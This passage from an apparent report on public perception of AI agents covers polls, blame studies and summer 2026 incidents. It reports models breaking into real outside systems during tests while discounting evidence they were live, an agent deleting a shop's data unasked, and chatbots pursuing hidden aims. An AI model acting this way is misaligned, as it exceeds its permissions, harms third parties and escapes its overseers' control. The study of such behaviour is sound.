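| Why the feed shows some posts and leaves out others | 2006 | at most 47% in 2018 | more than 12 |

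Counting from wide deployment instead of first use would shorten each of these estimates by years. Few drivers in the 2018 IIHS survey had used a Level 2 system, and Facebook was far smaller in 2006 than in September 2014, when it had 864 million daily users.

Guessing, by contrast, inflates the score. Two of the seven descriptions were correct, so someone guessing at random had a 29% chance of being right. If J.D. Power kept the same options, a score of 58% in 2026 means only about 41% knew the answer, so most still didn't know it after ten years.

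The delay in public understanding varies as much between questions about the same system as it does between partially automated cars and algorithmic feeds. People may have learned within a couple of years that a car needs supervision, but they took far longer to distinguish assisted driving from full automation. Understanding by half of users is also a low threshold, because if 60% of drivers know that Autopilot needs supervision, the other 40% are still a danger on the road.

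### What taught people and what did not

Using a system taught people little by itself. On Facebook, years of membership made no difference to whether people knew that it filtered posts. Mason and colleagues cite a 2021 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners of adaptive cruise control scored 52% on a test about it and non-owners scored 47%. The two groups also scored similarly on its limitations. People have little reason to think about when a system will fail if it works smoothly every day. The Facebook users who learned most had something to compare, such as one friend's posts with another's. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, and they could see how many people each post reached.

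Crashes are highly visible failures, but they did not correct the beliefs of many regular users. After years of crash reports, 42% of Autopilot users were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Users of the feed, by contrast, could not learn from its failures, because when it left out a friend's post, it looked as if the friend hadn't posted.

Written warnings also did little. Tesla's manual stated clearly that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Fewer than one in six buyers in the survey by Mason and colleagues recalled hearing from the seller about the system's operating requirements or when it might not work as expected. Dashboard displays can also be hard to understand. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard, after giving half of them a short briefing on its icons. Most, briefed or not, struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle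 ahead was too far away for the system to detect. The briefing helped people notice when lane centring had switched off, though they often couldn't explain why.

The most effective disclosure in these studies was the comparison that Eslami and colleagues built from each person's own feed. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up, and 83% of those 30 said they had changed how they used Facebook. People who had found the study interesting were probably more likely to reply. Even so, people seem to learn more from an example from their own account than from a general warning.

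News coverage was effective at informing people about robotaxis, which are easy to film, and most Americans know about them without having ridden in one. Coverage did much less to inform people about the feed's filtering, at least among the few people in Illinois who knew about it.

### Which precedent fits AI agents

An agent working inside a company can go unnoticed, as Facebook's feed did. A customer whose refund request fails may blame an unhelpful employee, much as Facebook users blamed their friends. The agent may be even harder to discover than the feed, because Facebook users could visit a friend's page and find the posts they had missed, but a customer can't see how the company handled anyone else's complaint. Unless companies tell customers when an agent has acted, the feed's delay of seven years or more is the better guide for agents of this kind.

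A personal agent resembles driver assistance in that it is branded and advertised, and its owner knows it is there. The owner is most likely to err by trusting it too much after a few months without trouble. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let every action through about twice as often as newer users. This looks like the same habit, although programmers may also have learned which actions are safe to let through.

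The cars are a weaker guide to how long people would go on overestimating agents. Level 2 cars have needed supervision for a decade, so anyone who thought they didn't was wrong the whole time. The length of task an agent can complete has been doubling in months, so someone who overestimates today's agents may be right about next year's without having learned anything.

The feed is the better precedent for most people now, because far more people deal with companies that could be using agents than have an agent of their own. Those who have one can make both mistakes at once. A driver can see the steering wheel turning, but the owner of a shopping agent may trust it to find the right television without realising that it can also open the email account where the receipts arrive.

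## What personal use and news of incidents do to perception

People can learn what AI agents do by using one or by following the news, but so far neither has clearly brought public perception up to date with the agents in use. Heavy users of AI trust it more than other people do, but they don't seem to understand it much better. Some people who build their own agents know how the agents work and still feel that the agents make their own choices. In summer 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Polls in September found widespread fear of AI, but much of that fear predated the disclosures.

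### Heavy users and everyone else

In late May 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,501 American adults, 18% of whom used AI several times a day. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that these heavy users differed from adults overall by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. For example, 43% of heavy users said they would be more likely to support a political candidate who used AI to write speeches or advertisements, compared with 17% of all adults. The network released the poll on the day of its gala, whose sponsors include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, and it gives the full results only to journalists who ask.

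Heavy users seem both more careless and more careful than adults overall. In the week before the poll, 58% had acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. But 34% said they always checked AI's answers, compared with 15% of all adults.

Part of the explanation is that a third of Americans had never used a chatbot, so they had no answers to check. Another 18% used AI several times a day, and 58% of these heavy users acted without checking, which accounts for about 10 of the 25 points (0.18 × 58). The remaining 49% or so used AI less often. If the people who had never used a chatbot contributed nothing, the other 15 points came from these lighter users, so about 30% of them acted without checking. The same method gives the share of them who always checked.

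| Group | Acted on an unchecked answer in the past week | Always check |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | about 25% | 15% |
| Heavy users | 58% | 34% |
| Lighter users (estimated) | about 30% | about 18% |

Heavy users also get many more answers, so they have more chances to skip a check. If a person acts on each answer unchecked with probability q, and gets n answers a week, the chance of doing so at least once is

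1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose lighter users get 5 answers a week and heavy users get 50 (both numbers are invented). To match the table, q would have to be about 7% for lighter users and 1.7% for heavy users. Heavy users would then be about a quarter as likely to let any given answer through, but still almost twice as likely to have let through at least one. The poll therefore doesn't show that using AI makes people careless. The same arithmetic makes a lapse more likely for owners of agents, because an agent may take dozens of actions for every answer a chatbot gives.

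The Morning Consult poll can't show that heavy use causes trust, because it questioned each person only once and people who already trusted AI probably use it more. The published results don't include a question on agents, so they don't show whether heavy users know more about them. In the Rutgers quiz, daily users did barely better than everyone else on how AI works.

People who have never used AI tend to expect worse from it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62% did. Yet Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Someone who gets useful answers from AI every day can expect it to do some good and still worry about losing a job to it.

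If using AI reassured people, fear should have fallen as use spread, but it rose. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Know a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% | 45% |
| AI affects my daily life a lot | 21% | 21% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |

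Something else may have increased people's fear while their own use was reducing it. But many people started using AI that year without feeling they knew more about it or that it affected their lives more.

### People who build their own companions

Someone who has built an agent should be harder to mislead about it than anyone else. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had set up their own AI companions. The women had added features to general-purpose models, such as long-term memory, software tools and timers that start the model when nobody has written to it. Six of the ten had never programmed before, and nine described their companion as a romantic partner.

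These women understood the mechanisms and still experienced the companion as someone separate from themselves. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. Later, a timer she had set started the agent, and it searched the school's website without being asked, which moved her. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she answered that the program only woke the agent, and that its choice of activity was "something he decided at that moment".

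She describes the agent's autonomy accurately. She had given it tools and an occasion to act, and the model chose the action without her approval. Most of the public doesn't know that software can do this. But she may be wrong that the agent *wanted* anything. Another participant said she knew that AI had no consciousness, but that it felt more like a being with a soul.

So learning how an agent works can correct a person's beliefs about its autonomy without lowering perceived agency. It may even raise perceived agency, because someone who knows exactly which steps she programmed can recognize the steps the agent takes without her instructions.

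Using an agent taught some of the women about permissions, usually after something had gone wrong. One companion changed files on its owner's computer and broke its own messaging connection, and the owner then restricted it to reading files. Another participant let her agent act freely except when spending money, so it had to ask her before paying for a takeaway. Drivers of partly automated cars learned much less from other people's crashes. The companion's mistake, by contrast, happened on its owner's computer, and she could change the setting that had allowed it.

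Feng and colleagues sought interviewees who had posted publicly about building a companion and had a lasting relationship with it. These criteria probably excluded people who built one and saw only software. The interviews show that people can understand how a companion works and still have a strong sense of another mind, but not how often this happens.

People who use agents they didn't build have less to learn from. Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, without running it. The two kinds of program use the same timers and memory, and much of the difference between them never appears on the screen. When a user declines a game, the companion N.E.K.O waits longer before offering another. Another companion, Miru, stores the user's responses to its earlier messages in a record of how the relationship is developing,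 and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. A user of either program would see only that it left them alone for a while after they declined.

Work done in the background can also mislead users when they learn about it. A companion called pulse runs on a timer. Each time the timer goes off, the model can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even when the model rests, the program saves a note about the episode for it to read later. If the companion then mentions its quiet afternoon, the user learns that something happened while they were away, but the remark suggests that the companion has a private life. Another assistant might spend the same afternoon rewriting its records about the user and not mention it.

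### A chatbot with an agenda

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot called Day and gave it goals that its users didn't know about. Before each session, one language model read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the user and a list of aims for the conversation. A second model then chatted with the user, with those aims in its instructions. The aims were personal, such as exploring the roots of a participant's guilt.

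Twenty-two adults, whose average age was 24, talked to Day for an average of 3.4 hours over about a month. Eleven of them reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. Day did have instructions to pursue particular aims. Others were surprised to learn this, and a participant who worked in machine learning had "no clue" that Day had goals. Many people can use a system for weeks without noticing that it pursues goals, even when they can read every message. They have much less evidence of what an agent on a company's server is pursuing.

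At the end of the study, the researchers showed each participant the profile and the aims. All 22 then saw their past conversations differently, and 11 looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. But 16 still thought that Day had adapted to them, and participants kept describing what it "wanted" or "decided". One participant thought the explanation made no difference, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one.

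Phrases like "Day wanted depth" are weak evidence of belief, since people use them as shorthand for what a program does. That explanation works less well for the 16 who still credited Day with adapting. They may well have been right, because a language model's replies do depend on earlier messages.

The study modestly supports the goal-pursuit prediction, that people see agency in goal-directed behaviour. Day's persistence gave participants the sense that it had an agenda, although eight thought it seemed fake when it kept returning to the same topics. Humanlike behaviour sometimes made Day seem less agentic, and five participants objected when it claimed to have made coffee or eaten lunch. The evidence is limited because Yun and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, several participants had technical training, and the interviewers asked directly how agentic Day felt. Day also had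 no tools, so participants learned nothing about what an agent can do outside a chat.

### The incidents of summer 2026

News of incidents can reach people who have never used an agent, and there was a lot of it in summer 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

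According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and neither company knew about it at first. CNN reported a similar incident in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

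These events are close to a natural experiment on perception, because they showed agents acting without approval and pollsters happened to ask about AI in the weeks before and after.

### What the polls found in September

Five polls came out within two weeks. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Another YouGov analysis that month covered fears that AI could end humanity.

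Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Large majorities also wanted stronger safety rules.

Respondents could pick only one of the two dangers, even if both worried them very much, so the 33% is not the share of people who worry about agents. The question supplied the term, so the figure also doesn't show how many people had already heard of agents. In February, when Pew Research Center asked Americans what kind of AI came to mind, fewer than one in 200 named agents.

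The two Quinnipiac results also show that people can fear AI without seeing much agency in it. If 73% of Americans worry about survival and 52% worry more about human misuse, at least 25% (73 + 52 − 100) must think AI might threaten humanity but see the greater danger in the people who use it. That view is reasonable, and it doesn't require any beliefs about what an agent can do alone.

### Did the news cause the fear?

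The fairest test of whether an event made people more afraid compares answers to the same question before and after it, because high levels of fear afterward don't show that the event caused them.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026, before 30 July) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
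| Quinnipiac: the same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |

The two large increases came before Anthropic's first disclosure. Semafor reported the Gallup result on 29 July, the day before the disclosure. Gallup (2026) had also found 40% in 2023, so the increase returned opinion to its level of three years before. Opinion can evidently rise or fall by eight or nine points without any news of models breaking into companies.

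The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points from August to September, to its highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March. But the rise could be chance. The September poll of 1,277 people had a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was about the same, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 4.2 points. August is also a poor baseline because Anthropic had already made its first disclosure by then.

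Quinnipiac's question allows a cleaner comparison, because March was well before the summer. The share expecting more harm than good rose by nearly a point a month from April 2025 to March 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 61% by the end of September, but it stayed close to its March level. At least by this measure, fear had stopped growing during the months when the news was most alarming.

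The news may still have had an effect. Much of the earlier rise came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which left fewer undecided people by the summer. The question was also about "day-to-day" life, so a person could read that a model had broken into a company, become much more worried about AI, and still expect it to help with homework and emails.

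Answers to questions about survival or about AI acting on its own should shift more after such news, but a single poll result of 73% can't show whether the figure was 60% or 75% in June. The panel in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) would better detect a change, but its second round of interviews ended before Anthropic's first disclosure, so it shows only what people thought beforehand. A third round with the same questions would be more useful than another new poll.

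Other news could also have raised public concern. By September, 69% of Americans had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters. Their warnings could frighten the public even if no model had ever left its test environment. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned over the danger of AI that month, and data centres had become a local issue before the November elections. Surveys that measure only the level of concern can't separate these causes.

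Politics made a difference too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The difference is more likely to come from people taking cues from politicians and commentators they trust than from people learning what the technology could do. Learning should have moved both groups in the same direction, unless only one of them saw the news. Because the comparison covers three years, most of the liberal increase may have happened before the summer.

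Most of the measured increase in public fear came before the incidents. The incidents may have added a few points, but the polls don't establish that.

### More afraid or better informed?

Even a clear rise in fear would not show that public understanding of AI agents had caught up. Two people might read the same story about a model breaking into a company, and both might tell a pollster that they are more worried. One has decided that AI has turned against humans, while the other has learned that an agent with internet access can do damage by following a task too single-mindedly, and that the people running it may not notice. Only the second would have a better idea of what to check before giving an agent a password.

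A quiz could distinguish them if it mixed true statements about agents with false ones. Let H be the share of true statements that people accept and F the share of false ones. The difference, H − F, measures how well they can tell the two apart. News that makes people readier to believe anything dramatic about AI raises both H and F, while news that informs them raises H without raising F. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

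| | True statements accepted, H | False statements accepted, F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| After, more fear only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After, more understanding | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

A survey with only true statements, such as "an AI agent can enter another company's systems without an instruction to do so", would show the same 20-point improvement in the second and third rows and count frightened people as informed. A false statement, such as the claim that today's agents need approval for every step, should test for complacency as well as alarm.

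The limited evidence suggests that fear of AI and knowledge of it change independently. In the year before the incidents, Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by 11 points while self-rated knowledge fell by 2. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, articles about the dangers of AI made readers much more negative about its effect on society but didn't clearly change their view of whether humans might lose control of it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and a person can be angry about jobs or data centres without knowing anything about agents.

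News coverage taught people about robotaxis, but anyone watching footage of one can see that the driver's seat is empty. A break-in by an AI model leaves nothing comparable to show on television, so most people will have learned about it from a headline containing "rogue" or "hacked". Those words suggest motives but don't explain what access the model had or how long it ran before anyone stopped it.

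## Whom people blame when an agent causes harm

After an AI agent deletes a shop's records or breaks into a bank, people can blame the agent, its user, the company that built it, or the victim. How they divide the blame shows how much agency they see in the agent and in the humans around it. It also affects whom they want to regulate, since someone who blames careless users has little reason to ask for stricter testing of agents. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people blame an agent when they know it chose a harmful method on its own. But an agent can't pay damages, and some of its blame then moves to users and victims instead of the company.

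### How people work out blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe the Path Model of Blame, in which blame results from a series of questions. People first ask whether someone caused the harm, then whether that person did so intentionally. If so, they ask why. In an earlier version of the model (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), someone who causes harm intentionally gets very little blame if they have a good justification and the most blame if they don't. If the harm was unintentional, people ask whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and could have (capacity).

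Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model on 199 Americans who acted as mock jurors. One of their four scenarios involves an AI agent. A shop owner and a restaurant owner share a web server, which the shop owner manages. He has ignored two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention the shop's files. The agent finds the server full and deletes all the order data more than a week old without asking. Most of it belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000. Nobody meant any harm, so blame depends on obligation and capacity, which the researchers set as follows:

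| Party | Should have prevented it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner (the victim) | Yes, he had promised to manage the server properly | Yes, by making backups |
| Restaurant owner (the user) | No, he had no role in managing the server | Yes, by mentioning the shop's data |
| AI company | No, it had no duty to check who owned the files | Yes, by making the agent ask before deleting |

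The model predicts that the shop owner will receive the most blame, and participants gave him 41% of the fault on average once they could no longer blame the agent. Across all four scenarios, the model predicted the order of blame better than the amounts. When a juror's answers put one party higher on the path than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% expected by chance. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance.

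Mistaken beliefs about agents matter most when people judge capacity, or whether someone could have prevented the harm. Someone who assumes that the restaurant owner approved each deletion will think he could easily have stopped the deletions. Someone who thinks the agent has a will of its own may conclude that the company could not have stopped them. Both would be wrong, and they would blame different people even if they agreed on what people owe each other.

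### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. American news outlets focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors on that model and had begun to replace them. The two junior pilots had also done most of their flying in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the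 automation, which left them badly prepared to take over in an emergency.

Within days of a self-driving Uber test car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may have been partly to blame. But her job was to watch a car that usually drove itself and react at once when it failed, which people do poorly.

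The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, after investigators had spent months on the causes. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Like the safety driver, a person who approves an agent's payment is visibly present at the moment of harm but unaware of most of what led up to it.

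Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people misplace blame this way. In experiments, researchers can vary what the machine and the human did and measure how the blame changes.

### Who chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five studies from March 2026 with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In most versions of the scenario, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated each party separately, so they could give everyone 100.

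The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders it to get money by breaking into the accounts, which is misuse. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the bank. In the third, he mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek money to increase its own influence. The last two versions are misalignment, because the AI does harm nobody asked for.

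| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the method, its blame was 27 points higher and that of the user, Brown, was 37 points lower. Blame barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal. Blame is therefore a crude measure of how much autonomy people see in a system. Participants seem to have cared mainly about whether Brown or the AI had decided to commit the crime. Brown still received almost half the maximum blame just for mentioning that he needed money.

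After a real incident, people often have to guess who made that decision. Someone who thinks of AI as a chat assistant will probably assume that the user ordered the hack. Suppose a share m of the public makes this mistake about an agent that in fact chose the method, and that these people judge the user as participants did in the version with an explicit order. The user's average blame is then

87m + 50(1 − m) = 50 + 37m

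If half the public makes the mistake, the blame placed on the user rises from 50 to about 69, even though nobody judges careless users more harshly than before.

In the third study, Brown and the AI swapped roles. The AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the accounts. The ratings of blame below put a human and an AI in the same position:

| Conduct | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
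| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI for the same conduct. The difference was smallest when the hacker chose the crime and largest when the hacker was following orders, perhaps because people think only a human can refuse an order. Some of the difference may come from participants not taking the swapped story seriously, because in it the AI wants to fund its own political campaign.

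The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had not done enough safety testing, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The developer pointed out that users should watch it continuously. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68, and Brown only 36, even though a story like this seems likely to turn the user into a moral crumple zone. Brown's score was also lower than the 50 he had received in the second study, when participants read nothing about the developer. The two stories differed in other ways, so the developer's failure may not explain the whole drop.

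In the fifth study, participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the AI chose the method, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame, the model 70 and Brown 28. People may therefore blame a user less when they are told more about how the agent works. All five studies used the same bank and an obviously wrong crime, so people might rate an agent's more ordinary mistakes differently.

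### When the AI cannot bear fault

A court can't order an AI to pay compensation, so a jury that blames an AI has to reassign the AI's share of the fault to other parties. Nguyen and colleagues studied how mock jurors do this. After training in the basic legal tests for negligence, each juror read two scenarios and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

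About 36% of the jurors put some fault on the AI in at least one scenario. That is far fewer than one might expect from the bank studies, but these jurors were judging legal fault, and any point they gave the AI was one they couldn't give someone else. They blamed the AI in 37% of judgements about the deleted files and 40% of those about a leaked manuscript. In the manuscript case, a model had memorised an unpublished novel and reproduced parts of it for strangers. It had not acted as an agent, so people don't need to see much autonomy in an AI to blame it.

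In the manuscript case, an author emails his novel to a friend, who uploads it to an AI for feedback. The company trains the AI on the upload, the text leaks, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors first divided the fault identically, then revised it in different ways.

| | Author | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, with the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
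| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire share to the company. Juror B kept the other three shares in proportion. If the AI's share is a, expressed as a fraction, this means

new share = old share / (1 − a)

so the company's 40% became 0.40/0.85, or 47%. Juror C gave more to the author and the user than this formula would, and took 10 points *away* from the company, although no new facts about it had come to light.

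If each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the company owes the author $55,000 under Juror A's division and $30,000 under Juror C's. The most the author can recover from both defendants falls from $90,000 to $75,000. If the user has no money, the author gets only the company's payment. In a state where a victim with any fault recovers nothing, the author would get nothing under any of these divisions.

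Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage", and its frequency depends on which juror is the standard. With Juror A as the standard, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgements that had put fault on the AI, or 73%. This standard assumes that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, and not everyone agrees that it should. With Juror B as the standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people look for someone else to blame, because it leaves out those who only rescaled the shares of blame.

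In most judgements, jurors did not blame the AI to begin with, so leakage affected about 18% of all judgements by the first standard and 7% by the second. The experiment also had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, and some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. The jurors all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, whereas real juries are more mixed and discuss the case.

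### Does perceived agency predict blame?

At the end of the study, the jurors rated how capable the AI systems they use every day are of planning and self-control (agency) and of feeling pain and pleasure (experience). Neither rating predicted well the share of fault a juror gave the AI. The correlation was 0.12 for agency (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience.

Random error in the ratings may have hidden part of the relationship. The agency ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no random error. The usual correction divides the observed correlation of 0.12 by the square root of the reliability, which raises it to about 0.15, still a weak correlation.

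By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. The mock jurors, however, rated the AI they use every day, which for most people is a chatbot, rather than the system in the scenario. Someone may see little agency in ChatGPT and still blame an agent that deleted files without asking. In the bank studies, blame depended heavily on who chose the crime. To find out whom people would blame, a survey should therefore ask them who they think made the harmful decision, because a general rating of AI's agency is a poor guide.

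People who see too little agency in a system blame users who could not have controlled it, while those who see too much may excuse the company. One mock juror gave the file-deleting agent 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone first, and put no separate blame on the company because the company was not directly involved in the deletion. Yet it was clear from the scenario that the company could easily have built the agent to ask before deleting. Another juror gave the agent 35% but recognised that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

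Headlines about "rogue" AI encourage the first juror's mistake. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the people who ran the tests were responsible for preventing the configuration error. The developer's 82 points in the bank study suggest that the public can blame an AI heavily without excusing the company, at least when people know what the company did wrong. After a real incident, the public may not learn what the company did wrong for months, if ever.

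### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Colorado has settled part of this question by law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers discrimination lawsuits over decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, that automated technology materially influenced. Courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer that made the technology and how much with the deployer that used it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in May that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it.

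The rule assigns no fault to the technology, and using it is not a defence. The rule also doesn't shift fault to the person who suffered the discrimination, unless existing law already allows that. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. In general, neither the developer nor the deployer can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

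This keeps much of the blame from shifting to victims, but it could still shift to the user. For example, a jury that thinks of a hiring system as a simple tool might blame the employer that bought it (the "deployer" in Colorado's act) for a flaw that only the developer could have found. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. This would let a victim collect full compensation from either party at fault, which helps if the user has no money. Colorado's act doesn't create such liability beyond what existing law permits.

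The act does give people better information for deciding whom to blame. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, explain in plain language what part it played. But the rule on dividing fault applies only to discrimination, so a Colorado jury in a case like the shop's deleted records would have to decide for itself how much the restaurant owner could have done to stop the agent.

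## How perceived agency affects demand for oversight

People who think of AI as a chat assistant have less reason to want rules for agents, but polls and experiments only partly support the idea that underestimating agents leads the public to ask for too little oversight. Large majorities already want tighter control of AI, and making an AI seem more autonomous does not clearly increase support for banning advanced AI. But few people prioritize AI when they vote, and many of the measures the public supports have little to do with agents.

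### How much oversight people already want

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Sixty-four percent of all respondents also thought that AI was developing too quickly.

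Other American polls had similar results. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 74% thought it very important. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky one.

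This demand predates the news about models breaking into companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer interviews before Anthropic's first disclosure, and 68% of respondents already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The share answering "too little" was up from 65% in spring, a rise small enough to be chance.

British demand for oversight is just as high. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, polled 1,928 British adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important, and only 1% thought it not at all important. Eighty-nine percent wanted the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of harmful tools, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing. Parker works for the institute and argues for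 stricter rules.

Some of these figures depend on how pollsters ask the question. *The AI Safety Majority* covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Some questions asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement. Others, which appear in the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), asked them to choose between two policies. The table adds a similar question from Rutgers.

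| Measure | Form of question | For | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | agree or disagree | 86% | – |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | agree or disagree | 82% | – |
| Required government review, instead of voluntary review | choice | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government, instead of by companies | choice | 62% | 24% |
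| Strict regulation, instead of minimal regulation (Rutgers) | choice | 59% | 25% |

Support was about 20 points lower when people had to choose. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and nobody has to give anything up to support an off switch. The measures also differ, so the question format may not explain the whole drop. But even when people had to choose, supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

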